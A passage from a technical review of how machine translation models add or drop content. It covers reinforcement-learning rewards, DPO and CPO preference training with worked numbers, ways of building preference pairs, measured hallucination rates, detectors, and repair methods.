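| Ordinary fine-tuning instead | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| RIVAL, round 3 | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.5 |

Updating the reward model clearly helped in the second round, but in the third, the ratings fell while CometKiwi scores kept rising. Li and colleagues think that a reward based only on comparisons leaves the model too much freedom, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. With this added training, BLEU on English-to-Chinese translation from WMT rose from 34.8 to 39.4 over the three rounds, whereas without it BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1.

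They didn't report testing BLEU prediction on subtitles, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the invented content. GPT-4o also supplied the target translations and then rated the results, which may be another case of interference. If GPT-4o's subtitles regularly contain a certain kind of addition, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to subtitles that contain it.

### TranslateGemma's five rewards

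Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) is unusually open about the rewards behind a released translation model. TranslateGemma is a version of the general language model Gemma 3. After fine-tuning on translations, Google trained it with five rewards at once:

| Reward | What it checks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without a reference | quality given the source | whole output |
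| AutoMQM | translation errors, given the source | marked words |
| ChrF | overlap with a machine-written reference | whole output |
| Naturalness judge | whether the text reads like a native speaker's | marked words |
| General reward model | reasoning, following instructions and other skills | whole output |

AutoMQM is a language model trained on human MQM annotations to mark errors in a translation. Its advantage over a single score is that training can penalise the faulty words alone. Suppose a translation is above average and every token gets an adjustment of +0.5. A reward for the whole output would then reinforce "breathtaking" along with everything else. If AutoMQM marks that word and subtracts 1, its adjustment becomes −0.5 and the other words keep theirs. (The numbers are invented, and the actual system also rescales the totals.)

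If AutoMQM marks additions, this penalises them more precisely than a length range or a count of unaligned words does. Omissions are harder to penalise this way because a missing clause leaves no words in the translation to mark, so most of the penalty for them presumably has to come from the scores for the whole output.

The five rewards are not fully independent. To produce the machine-written references, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each source 128 times, and MetricX-24 selected the best results. If MetricX fails to penalize an addition in a reference, ChrF will reward the same addition in the model's output. MetricX was also one of the two automatic metrics in the evaluation. The largest model's average MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and its COMET score rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The report presents the COMET result as a sign that the improvement carries over to metrics not used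 in training, but Pombal and colleagues' findings weaken this evidence.

The human evaluation, in which professional translators annotated errors in ten directions, is more informative. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3 of the same size in seven of them. For English to Marathi, the average penalty fell from 4.7 to 3.1. For the two directions into German, the models were about equal, even though the MetricX penalty for English to German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different test set. For Japanese to English, the penalty in the human evaluation rose from 11.6 to 13.4. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes this to mistranslated names and says that other types of error became less serious or less frequent. It gives no separate figures for additions and omissions.

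When Liu and colleagues later applied WALAR to the smallest TranslateGemma model, its average spBLEU across 1,414 translation directions rose from 16.0 to 17.0. The five original rewards had therefore left room for improvement, although extra training on many more language pairs may explain part of the gain.

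## Training on pairs of faithful and unfaithful translations

Cross-entropy training gives the model only translations to imitate. If the reference for "Die Brücke bleibt gesperrt" is "The bridge remains closed.", the loss raises the probability of the full stop after "closed" and lowers the probability of every other token there, including a comma. The model never trains on what it would write after that comma.

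In preference optimisation, each training item includes a rejected translation, such as "The bridge remains closed, police said", alongside the source and a preferred translation. Training raises the probability of the preferred translation relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues did this in 2019 to reduce omissions, using shortened references as the rejected translations. Language model developers now mostly use a loss that came from work on chat assistants.

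### The DPO and CPO losses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without it by taking the formula for the best possible model P under a KL penalty of strength β and solving it for the reward:

R(x, y) = β × log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + constant

P₀ is again the starting model, kept as a frozen copy. The constant is the same for all outputs of one source, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them, and the developer can train P on the pairs directly. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss is

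L = −log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)]), where g(y) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

The term g(y) is the change in an output's log-probability since training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred translation has gained more log-probability than the rejected one. Pairs the model already separates well have less influence on the update. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

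Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, adapted the loss to translation. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops the frozen copy, which saves memory and time, and adds ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred translation:

L = −log σ(β × [log P(preferred | x) − log P(rejected | x)]) − log P(preferred | x)

The second term is included because the first depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected translations. If the preferred translation's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's falls by 10, the first term improves even though the model has become less likely to write the good translation.

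After "closed", the model that had learned to predict "police said" gives the full stop a probability of 0.69 and the comma 0.30. After the comma, it gives "police" 0.50 and then "said" 0.90. Suppose preference training changes the full stop to 0.95, the comma to 0.04 and "police" to 0.40, and leaves "said" unchanged. The table shows the effect with β at 0.1, a common setting, assuming the rest of each sentence has a probability of 1.

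| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of stopping after "closed" | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Log-probability of adding ", police said" | −2.00 | −4.24 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CPO, preference term | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| CPO, cross-entropy term (without the shared words) | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The four shared words have the same probability in both translations and cancel in the preference term, so the term depends only on the probability of the invented clause. Real pairs rarely differ in only one clause. If two translations also differ in word order and vocabulary, the loss does not distinguish those differences from the invented clause.

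The DPO loss is still 0.57 when the comma's probability has fallen to 4%. It drops below 0.05 only when the log-probability gap between the two translations has grown by about 30 nats, so training keeps widening the gap long after the model has practically stopped adding the clause.

### Why length matters

Like log-probabilities, g is a sum over the tokens of an output. If training raises the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.05 nats, a 20-token output gains 1 nat and a 40-token output gains 2. Longer outputs therefore have more tokens that can widen the gap. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes DPO's tendency to produce long answers to this imbalance. It proposes computing the difference from an equal number of tokens sampled from each output.

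Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the tendency on dialogue and summarisation. The preferred answers in their training data were only 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data. They corrected this with one extra term:

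L = −log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)] + α × [length of preferred − length of rejected])

With α above zero, a pair has less influence if its preferred answer is the longer one. This kept lengths close to those of the model before DPO. A stronger KL penalty also shortened answers. But at the same average length, GPT-4 judged that models with the extra term beat human-preferred answers more often than models with only the stronger penalty, by up to 20 percentage points for dialogue and 15 for summaries.

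CPO has its own length effect because it compares raw log-probabilities. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.4 nats, and one translation has 40 tokens and the other 20. With β at 0.1, the preference term's gradient has a weight of 0.69 if the longer translation is preferred and 0.31 if the shorter one is, because the longer one starts out less probable.

In translation, the direction of any length bias depends on the errors in the rejected translations. If every rejected translation contains an addition, the preferred one is usually shorter, and the model can lower its loss partly by stopping earlier in general. Pairs in which the rejected translation omits content have the opposite effect. Park and colleagues' correction does not suit the first case because it would give more weight to pairs whose preferred translation is shorter.

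### Pairs for general quality

Xu and colleagues built their pairs from about 2,000 sentences per language pair. Each source sentence had three candidate translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4, and one by ALMA, the version of Llama 2 they wanted to improve. Two quality estimation models scored the candidates. The highest-scoring candidate became the preferred translation, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

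Training on pairs lets a faulty reference serve as a bad example instead of one to copy. One Chinese source says Martelly has been selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. The human reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", omits Haiti and the council's full name.

The table compares ways of training the 13-billion-parameter ALMA on the same pairs. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET are the quality estimation models used to choose the pairs.

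| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 92.8 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Cross-entropy on preferred translations | 82.4 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 92.3 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| CPO | 85.7 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 89.1 |

DPO did slightly worse than no training. It improved significantly when Xu and colleagues added a cross-entropy term, so the lack of that term seems to explain much of its weakness.

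Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the pairs and to evaluate the result. They argue that metric bias can't explain the gain, because DPO and cross-entropy failed to exploit the same bias. That doesn't follow, since a method that learns more from the pairs would also learn more of the metrics' errors. Their human evaluation is better evidence. Bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. However, the ratings don't distinguish additions and omissions from other errors.

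### Pairs for severe hallucinations

CPO on general quality did not eliminate hallucinations. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, started from the seven-billion-parameter ALMA after Xu and colleagues' training. It still hallucinated in 127 of every 100,000 English news sentences, averaged over five target languages. They built new pairs from these failures:

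1. The model translated between 2 and 10 million English sentences into each language, because the failures are so rare.
2. A detector, BLASER 2.0-QE, rated how similar each translation was in meaning to its source, from 1 to 5. Tang and colleagues converted this to a hallucination score of 1 − BLASER / 5 and flagged every output that scored 0.5 or more. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones they checked.
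3. For each flagged sentence, the model sampled 40 new translations, and a multilingual sentence-embedding model picked the one closest in meaning to the source.
4. If the new translation scored below 0.5, it became the preferred translation, and the hallucination became the rejected one.

On development data, step 3 repaired 99.6% of hallucinations, so the model could nearly always properly translate the sentences it had first gotten wrong. The number of pairs produced ranged from 671 for German to 8,349 for Chinese. Tang and colleagues then trained with CPO, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score.

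Their comparison of the loss terms directly tests whether rejected examples matter. The table shows the number of hallucinations on the same 473,000 development sentences for each language.

| Target language | Before | Cross-entropy term only | Preference term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 216 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 124 | 5 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 441 | 72 | 37 |
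| Russian | 186 | 127 | 83,836 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 931 | 174 | 73 |

Training the model only to imitate the repaired translations made hallucinations more common in three of the five languages. The preference term alone sharply reduced them in four languages, but the model collapsed in Russian, probably because training lowered the probability of bad translations without anything to keep the probability of good ones high. Combining imitation with the preference term reduced hallucinations in all five languages.

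On separate test data, the average fell from 127 to 5 hallucinations per 100,000 sentences, a reduction of 96%. For French, Italian and Spanish, which had no training pairs, it fell from 273 to 30, a reduction of 89%. French improved least, from 399 to 77. Detecting and retranslating hallucinations at translation time would have left about 2 per 100,000 in the original five languages, but a provider would have to run the detector on every sentence.

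Training only on hallucination pairs lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in Xu and colleagues' original pairs raised it to 81.6 without increasing hallucinations.

Because the same detector chose the pairs and counted the remaining hallucinations, Tang and colleagues also checked the results with a simple program that looks for repeated phrases. It found that failures fell from 0.81% of outputs to 0.06%, so the model did improve on repetition. But repetition accounted for 58 to 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, and the rejected translations averaged 844 characters, compared with 168 for the preferred ones and 157 for the sources. A model could learn a good deal from such pairs just by learning to avoid overlong output, and the experiment doesn't separate that from learning to stay close to the source.

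### Pairs chosen by word alignment

Word alignment can find smaller faults than a detector of severe hallucinations can. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) collected three translations of each source: the human reference, one from ChatGPT and one from DeepL (or Google Translate for Icelandic). They used an aligner to compute each translation's coverage, the percentage of source words that match at least one word of the translation. They then labelled the translation with the highest coverage as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

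They removed pairs whose translations differed in coverage by less than 5 points or were too similar in meaning, and pairs whose preferred translation largely copied the source. About 20,000 pairs remained for training ALMA with DPO. One rejected human reference, "After the failure of the attempted coup," omits the name Fuller, which DeepL's translation included. Coverage was 60% for the reference and 84% for DeepL.

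To test for hallucinations and omissions, Wu and colleagues took the test sentences for which the original model's translations had the lowest COMET scores. They then had GPT-4 rate how well each translation covered its source, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Sentences per direction | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hardest | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| 200 hardest | 91.9 | 94.6 |
| 500 hardest | 95.3 | 96.5 |

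Three volunteers also compared translations of the 100 hardest Chinese-English sentences without knowing which model had produced them. The share of translations without omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share without hallucinations rose from 64% to 76%.

These gains are probably too high because the researchers picked sentences on which the original model had done worst, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of Llama 2. On the remaining sentences, the trained model had slightly lower COMET scores in all ten directions. Over the full test set, COMET rose by up to 0.35 points in the five directions into English and fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points in the five out of English. Wu and colleagues call the overall effect on quality mixed.

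Omissions improved more than hallucinations, as one would expect from how the pairs were chosen. Coverage counts source words only, so it measures recall, whereas the F1 reward in WALAR also counts unmatched words in the translation. Compare two translations of "Die Brücke bleibt gesperrt":

| Translation | German words matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| The bridge remains closed, police said. | 4 of 4 | 100% |

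If the aligner finds no match for "bleibt" in the first version, the second becomes the preferred translation. DPO would then teach the model to keep "remains" and also to add the mention of the police. This training can still make severe hallucinations rarer, because an output detached from its source usually leaves most of the source untranslated.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee the right meaning either. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the trained model restored "pictures" and "box", which the original model had dropped, but its translation placed the frame inside the box, a detail that isn't in the source.

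### Errors written to order

A developer can ask a model to write bad translations instead of waiting for it to make mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions* to build OVERMISS, a collection of 54,420 training examples. They gave GPT-3.5 a source text and its human translation, then asked it to imitate an unprofessional translator who omits or adds content.

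OVERMISS predates CPO and uses no preference loss. It places bad translations alongside correct ones in instruction examples and trains the model on these examples with ordinary cross-entropy. This raised LLaMA's BLEU on WMT news and other text by 0.7 to 3.1 points over a strong baseline in four translation directions. On a second test set, BLEU rose in two directions and fell in two. A faithfulness score based on word alignment rose from 87.9 to 88.8. Since OVERMISS also added training data, the gains may not all come from the contrast between good and bad translations.

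Chen and colleagues checked the generated errors with a word aligner:

| | Source words matched | Translation words matched |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 88% | 87% |
| Generated omissions | 58% | 72% |
| Generated additions | 70% | 58% |

The additions GPT-3.5 generated are obvious. In a 20-word translation containing them, about eight words have no match in the source, compared with fewer than three in a reference translation. These translations also match fewer of the source words, so GPT-3.5 evidently dropped or reworded content while adding to it. A model trained on them could learn that heavily altered translations are bad without learning that "breathtaking" was unsupported.

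Xu and colleagues found direct evidence that the kind of error in the rejected translations matters. They replaced these translations with damaged copies of the preferred ones, deleting about 15% of the words and swapping some adjacent words. For translation from English, CPO then raised the KIWI-XXL score only to 83.1, compared with 85.7 with natural rejected translations, and the XCOMET score barely changed. A competent translation model seldom scrambles its words, so learning to avoid this helps it little.

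### Errors that the pair-builder misses

All these methods depend on a tool that recognises the error first. A translation that wrongly names North Korea would probably pass Tang and colleagues' detector, because most of its meaning matches the source. It would also have full coverage under Wu and colleagues' aligner. Xu and colleagues' method would reject it only if their quality estimation models scored it lower than the alternatives.

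An unnoticed addition can end up in the preferred translation, because Tang and colleagues accept any replacement that scores below 0.5. The cross-entropy term in CPO then trains the model to reproduce that translation word for word.

Training has some effect on errors that the pair-builder did not flag. Tang and colleagues also counted outputs at lower thresholds, and the difference between the counts at neighbouring thresholds gives the number of outputs in each band. The figures are averages per language on the 473,000 test sentences.

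| Hallucination score | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or more (used in training) | 599 | 24 | 96% |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 1,007 | 185 | 82% |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 3,438 | 1,073 | 69% |

So the benefit extends below the threshold but weakens as the errors become less extreme. Even the lowest band is well above 0.25, the average score of the preferred translations in the training pairs. A good translation with two invented words might well score near that average, a range these counts don't cover.

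When the threshold for training pairs was lowered to 0.45, the model hallucinated more than three times as often (0.018% against 0.005%), even though the cutoff for counting a hallucination stayed at 0.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that having more pairs doesn't make up for their lower reliability.

Vajda, Vreš and Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, applied DPO to a Slovene language model, ranking pairs by simple rules and automatic metrics such as COMET. The trained model scored higher on COMET and avoided language and formatting errors more consistently. Programs can detect both kinds of error fairly easily, but they can't as easily detect a plausible adjective added in translation.

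The loss could handle small additions, as the police example shows, given suitable pairs. Human annotation could supply some. Where a professional has marked an addition, deleting the marked words and tidying the grammar gives a preferred translation that is otherwise the same. But marked additions are rare. The penalty Freitag and colleagues found for English-German machine translations amounts to at most one minor addition per 40 segments checked. Collecting 2,000 pairs, roughly the number Tang and colleagues used for Czech, would have meant checking at least 80,000 segments. The preferred translation would also be the shorter one in every pair, so the developer would need a matching set of omissions to keep the model from simply learning to write less.

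## How often systems add or drop content, and what detectors miss

Published estimates of how often translation systems add or drop content range from almost never to nearly half of all translations. Much of this range comes from real differences between systems and languages, but the estimates also count different things.

### Rates in translation-only networks

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports the broadest measurements. The researchers translated Wikipedia-style sentences from Flores-101 between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. They used three sizes of M2M-100, which handles 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a smaller network trained to imitate the largest of the three.

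They counted two kinds of severe failure. The first was an output on which the source had almost no influence, measured with ALTI+, which divides the influence on each prediction between the source and the prefix. The second was heavy repetition, where the most frequent four-word sequence in the output occurred at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. They excluded suspect outputs that other automatic scores rated well. The table shows the share of translations with these failures, averaged over translation directions. Low-resource languages are those with little translated text for training.

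| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0 |

A few very bad directions account for most of the low-resource average. For the largest model, the median low-resource direction had a hallucination rate of only 2.2%. Translation out of English was also worse than translation into it (6.2% against 1.8% for the smallest M2M model). Directions that didn't involve English could be even worse. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, directions with little or no training data.

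SMaLL100 has the fewest parameters but did far better than the others on low-resource languages. It was trained on the same number of sentence pairs for every translation direction, and its decoder, which produces the translation, has 3 layers instead of 12. The researchers suspect that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the source, and their ALTI+ measurements are consistent with this. They didn't test the two changes separately.

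Some of the failures came directly from the references. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for some of these among the reference translations in the web text used to build the training data.

Hallucinations were not generally more common in medical text. For low-resource languages, the largest M2M model's average hallucination rate was 0.6% on medical text and 1.0% on Wikipedia-style sentences in the same directions. Wang and Sennrich had found hallucinations in about a third of translations when a network trained on medical text translated other material. M2M was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs collected from the web, so it probably encounters less unfamiliar text.

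None of these figures includes a translation with one or two invented words. Human annotators can count those. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark unsupported and missing words in the outputs of a small version of NLLB-200, across 18 translation directions. The translators graded each error as word-level (one or two words), partial or full. They counted a wrong word as hallucinated only if they could find no plausible connection between it and a source word, and otherwise treated it as a mistranslation.

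In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% an omission. Dale and colleagues counted translations with both as hallucinations, so the 17% excludes them. In one word-level omission, the Arabic translation dropped "trusted to" from an English sentence saying that after the war Germans "aren't trusted to have many" submarines.

These percentages don't show how often the errors occur naturally. Strong models rarely fail on clean text, so the researchers added noisy online comments and picked many translations that automatic detectors had scored badly. The dataset is also small. *OTTAWA* (2024), a paper on a word aligner for finding such errors, reports 2,865 translations, or about 160 per direction, so 3% can mean five translations. The dataset was built to test detectors and is better suited to that than to estimating error rates.

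### Rates in language models

Tang and colleagues, who trained ALMA on pairs of hallucinated and repaired translations, also ran NLLB-200 on the same 473,000 English news sentences. They counted an output as a hallucination if their detector scored it 0.5 or higher. We can therefore directly compare ALMA, a language model, with NLLB-200, a translation-only network with 3.3 billion parameters.

| From English to | ALMA (7B), before their training | NLLB-200 (3.3B) |
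|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| German | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| Icelandic | 0.08% | 0.31% |
| Russian | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 0.46% | 8.1% |
| Average | 0.13% | 1.74% |

On average, NLLB-200 hallucinated almost 14 times as often as ALMA, which Tang and colleagues attribute to ALMA being the stronger translator. But Chinese accounts for 93% of NLLB-200's hallucinations, and without it the ratio is below 4.

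The measured hallucination rate depends almost as much on the detector's cutoff as on the choice of system. When Tang and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, ALMA's average rate rose from 0.13% to 1.07% on the same translations. The lower cutoff also flags more outputs that aren't clearly hallucinations.

Which sentences cause hallucinations also depends on the target language. Of roughly 2,200 sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, fewer than 20 did so in any one of the other four languages. Quotation marks in the source made hallucinations significantly more likely in Chinese, Czech and Russian, but not in German or Icelandic. A developer therefore can't test every language with the same list of difficult English sentences.

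For ChatGPT, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* reports only a stress test from March 2023. The researchers took sentences that all their systems translated acceptably and added misspellings, capitalisation errors or an extra common word. They counted a hallucination if the new translation had almost no overlap with the reference. Averaged over languages, the hallucination rate was 0.06% for low-resource languages, 0.18% for mid-resource ones and zero for high-resource ones. The failures were mostly off-target output, over-generation and failed attempts to translate. Asking ChatGPT again usually produced a proper translation.

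### What the WMT annotations count

In the 2025 round of the yearly WMT competition, annotators for most language pairs marked errors only as minor or major, so their annotations can't be used to calculate current rates of additions and omissions. Annotators for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese used MQM, which does categorize errors, but the official ranking combines all errors into one score. Freitag and colleagues could report additions and omissions separately for the 2020 systems because their annotators assigned every error to a category. WMT (2026) announced that humans would again evaluate the systems in its next competition, but their judgements will give a rate of additions only if they also record the type of each error.

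No natural rate of additions or omissions appears to be available for the leading language models of 2026. ALMA is built on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and its rate covers only severe failures in translation out of English. Nobody measured small additions in the older models either, so we can't assume that better models have made them rare in the same proportion.

### Why detection limits training

Reinforcement learning and preference training can act on an addition only if the scores or preferences reflect it. Suppose a model writes eight translations of a sentence about a balcony, and two add that the view is breathtaking. If the reward model gives those two the same scores as it would without the word, GRPO raises or lowers their probability only for other reasons, such as better grammar elsewhere. In preference training, an undetected addition doesn't cause a translation to be rejected.

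Tang and colleagues' training reduced some errors milder than those the detector had flagged, but there is no particular reason to expect that training a model not to produce a page of repetition will also make it less likely to add one unsupported adjective.

Detection also works better in some languages than in others. Dale and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a worse translation below a better one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hallucinations, the best average was 0.89 in high-resource languages and 0.79 in low-resource ones. Omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations.

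Most detectors that use only the two texts did badly in low-resource languages, presumably because they were trained on too little text in those languages. One that tests whether each text implies the other fell close to chance. Detectors that use the translation model's internal calculations were more robust. For omissions, the best method measured how much each source token contributed to the output. For hallucinations, the probability the model assigned to its output was the most stable signal across translation directions. Unlike most text-only detectors, BLASER 2.0-QE, which Tang and colleagues later used, did well in both high- and low-resource languages.

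This is a problem for rewards that come from external quality models, such as those of He and colleagues. These rewards are most attractive for languages with little translated text, where the quality models are least reliable. A developer could add an internal measure to the reward, but training would then change the network that produces the measurement.

### A quality model against word alignment

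Vasileva and Sim compared two ways of detecting over-generation in language model output. For the first, a quality estimation model, they took a multilingual network trained on about 850,000 human-rated translations and trained it further on artificial over-generations in 13 language pairs. The model gives the whole translation one score and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

The second detector, their alignment check, flags a translation if two or more neighbouring words in it have no link to the source. They also tried requiring three in a row.

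The test sets roughly follow the division of over-generations by how much of the output is detached from the source. In the table, "found" is the share of over-generations that the detector flagged, and "correct" is the share of its flags that were right. Two sets contain only over-generations, so every flag on them is correct.

| Test set | Over-generations | Quality model: found | Correct | Alignment: found | Correct |
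|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refusals and comments, from WMT 2024 | 54 of 4,901 | 80% | 86% | 100% | 89% |
| Artificial chatty openings | 695 of 695 | 22% | | 100% | |
| Partially detached, from a post-editing system | 22 of 44 | 36% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mixed examples from development work | 239 of 955 | 54% | 98% | 34% | 20% |
| Hallucinations of an older network | 380 of 380 | 25% | | 61% | |
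| Minimally detached (one or a few words) | 22 of 197 | 18% | 100% | 77% | 22% |

Detecting refusals looks almost solved, but the test was easy. Vasileva and Sim took the over-generations from translations that human raters had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100 and the faultless examples from those scored 100, and they left out everything in between.

The result for the older network is partly due to problems with the labels. The dataset labels "These are:" a hallucination when the German sentence means "These are the following points:", a label Vasileva and Sim reasonably dispute. The dataset also contains "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times as a translation of unrelated text.

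Neither detector is consistently better. Alignment easily catches a chatty opening, because it is a run of words with no source, while the quality model mostly misses it. The quality model did much better on the mixed development examples. Counting a flag from either detector raised the share of errors found in those examples to 75%, but only 36% of the flags were correct.

The quality model found 4 of the 22 minimally detached cases, and alignment also found those 4, so combining the two detectors caught no more than alignment alone. The 22 cases come from a small sample of 197 segments, translated between English and Italian by language models in 2023, so they don't show how common such additions are in general. They are also too few to measure the detectors precisely. Alignment's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 92%, and the quality model's from 5% to 40%.

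### Why short additions are the hardest to find

A detector that scores the whole sentence can miss a small addition because the rest of the translation is correct. LaBSE, for example, turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the two lists. "A breathtaking view of the sea" and "a view of the sea" mean nearly the same thing, so their lists are likely nearly the same. Earlier work found LaBSE to be among the best detectors of severe hallucinations, but in Vasileva and Sim's first experiments it was inadequate for detecting slight additions on the same topic.

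The model's own probability probably doesn't help much here either. It flags outputs with low probability, but any language model gives "breathtaking view" a high probability.

Alignment examines single words, but a real one-word addition is no bigger than the aligner's ordinary mistakes. Vasileva and Sim attribute all five of the aligner's misses to one-word additions. One of the printed examples adds two Italian words, "e luminoso" ("and bright"), so the aligner had presumably linked one of them to something in the source.

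Correct expansions also cause false alarms, because they add words that have no direct counterpart in the source. When a model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales", the alignment check flagged "del New South" as detached. Few of the 59 false alarms in this test were of this kind, but they might matter more with newer models that readily expand abbreviations.

Some alarms counted as false may not have been. An English writer was "keeping our fingers crossed that" a film would be selected for Cannes, and the Italian translation has "teniamo le dita incrociate e speriamo che" ("we keep our fingers crossed and hope that"). The idiom already implies the hope, but the Italian adds words to state it. The annotators didn't mark this as over-generation, and Vasileva and Sim are unsure whether that was right.

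Precision would fall much further on ordinary output. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 translations contain a small addition. At the rates in this test, alignment would find 77 of them but also flag about 3,300 of the other 9,900, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A preference dataset built from those flags would mostly train the model to avoid correct translations, particularly free ones that the aligner can't match word for word.

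The quality model raised no false alarms among the 175 segments without an over-generation, but with a sample this small, its true false alarm rate could still be almost 2%. At that rate, there would be about 170 false alarms in the same 10,000 translations, alongside 18 real additions.

### Repair after training

A provider can also correct the output without changing the model, usually by running a detector on every translation and replacing the ones it flags. Tang and colleagues compared several ways of replacing ALMA's hallucinations. Switching to NLLB-200 repaired 96.5% of them on average, but only 86.9% for Chinese, where NLLB-200 itself often hallucinates. Choosing among 40 new translations from ALMA, the same method they used to create their training pairs, did better.

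The detector that found the hallucinations also judged the repairs, so a successful replacement could still contain a smaller addition.

Retranslation itself adds little computation on average. At ALMA's rate of 0.127%, drawing 40 extra samples for each flagged sentence adds about one extra translation for every 20 sentences, though a user whose sentence is flagged waits longer.

Retranslating with a second model works less well if it shares the first one's faults. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, replacing one M2M model with another corrected repetition more often than output detached from the source. The paper suggests that the models make similar mistakes because they share training data. NLLB-200, from a different model family, improved the translations much more. ALMA could correct its own failures by sampling again because they mostly happened by chance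 in a single attempt, but resampling is less likely to help when a model has learned the wrong translation from its references.

Other methods act while the model is writing. In their survey of earlier work, Tang and colleagues mention contrastive decoding with a contrastive input, which Sennrich and others proposed in 2024. In source-contrastive decoding, the model also predicts the next token from an unrelated source, and the system penalises tokens that are probable in both cases:

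score(next token) = log P(token | source, prefix) − λ × log P(token | unrelated source, prefix)

This resembles the contrastive decoding that Zhang and colleagues tested on Llama 2, but their comparison removes the source instead of replacing it, so their results don't directly apply here.

An invented example shows what the comparison can and cannot detect. In the source, guests enjoy a view of the sea, the model has written "guests enjoy a" so far, and λ is 0.5.

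| Next word | Probability with the source | With an unrelated source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meal" | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| "breathtaking" | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| "view" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Ordinary greedy search would write "meal", which has nothing to do with the source. The contrastive score rules out "meal" because the model gives it a high probability after "enjoy a" whatever the source is. But "breathtaking" still scores higher than "view". "Breathtaking" is probable only because the source is about the sea, so the comparison counts it as supported.
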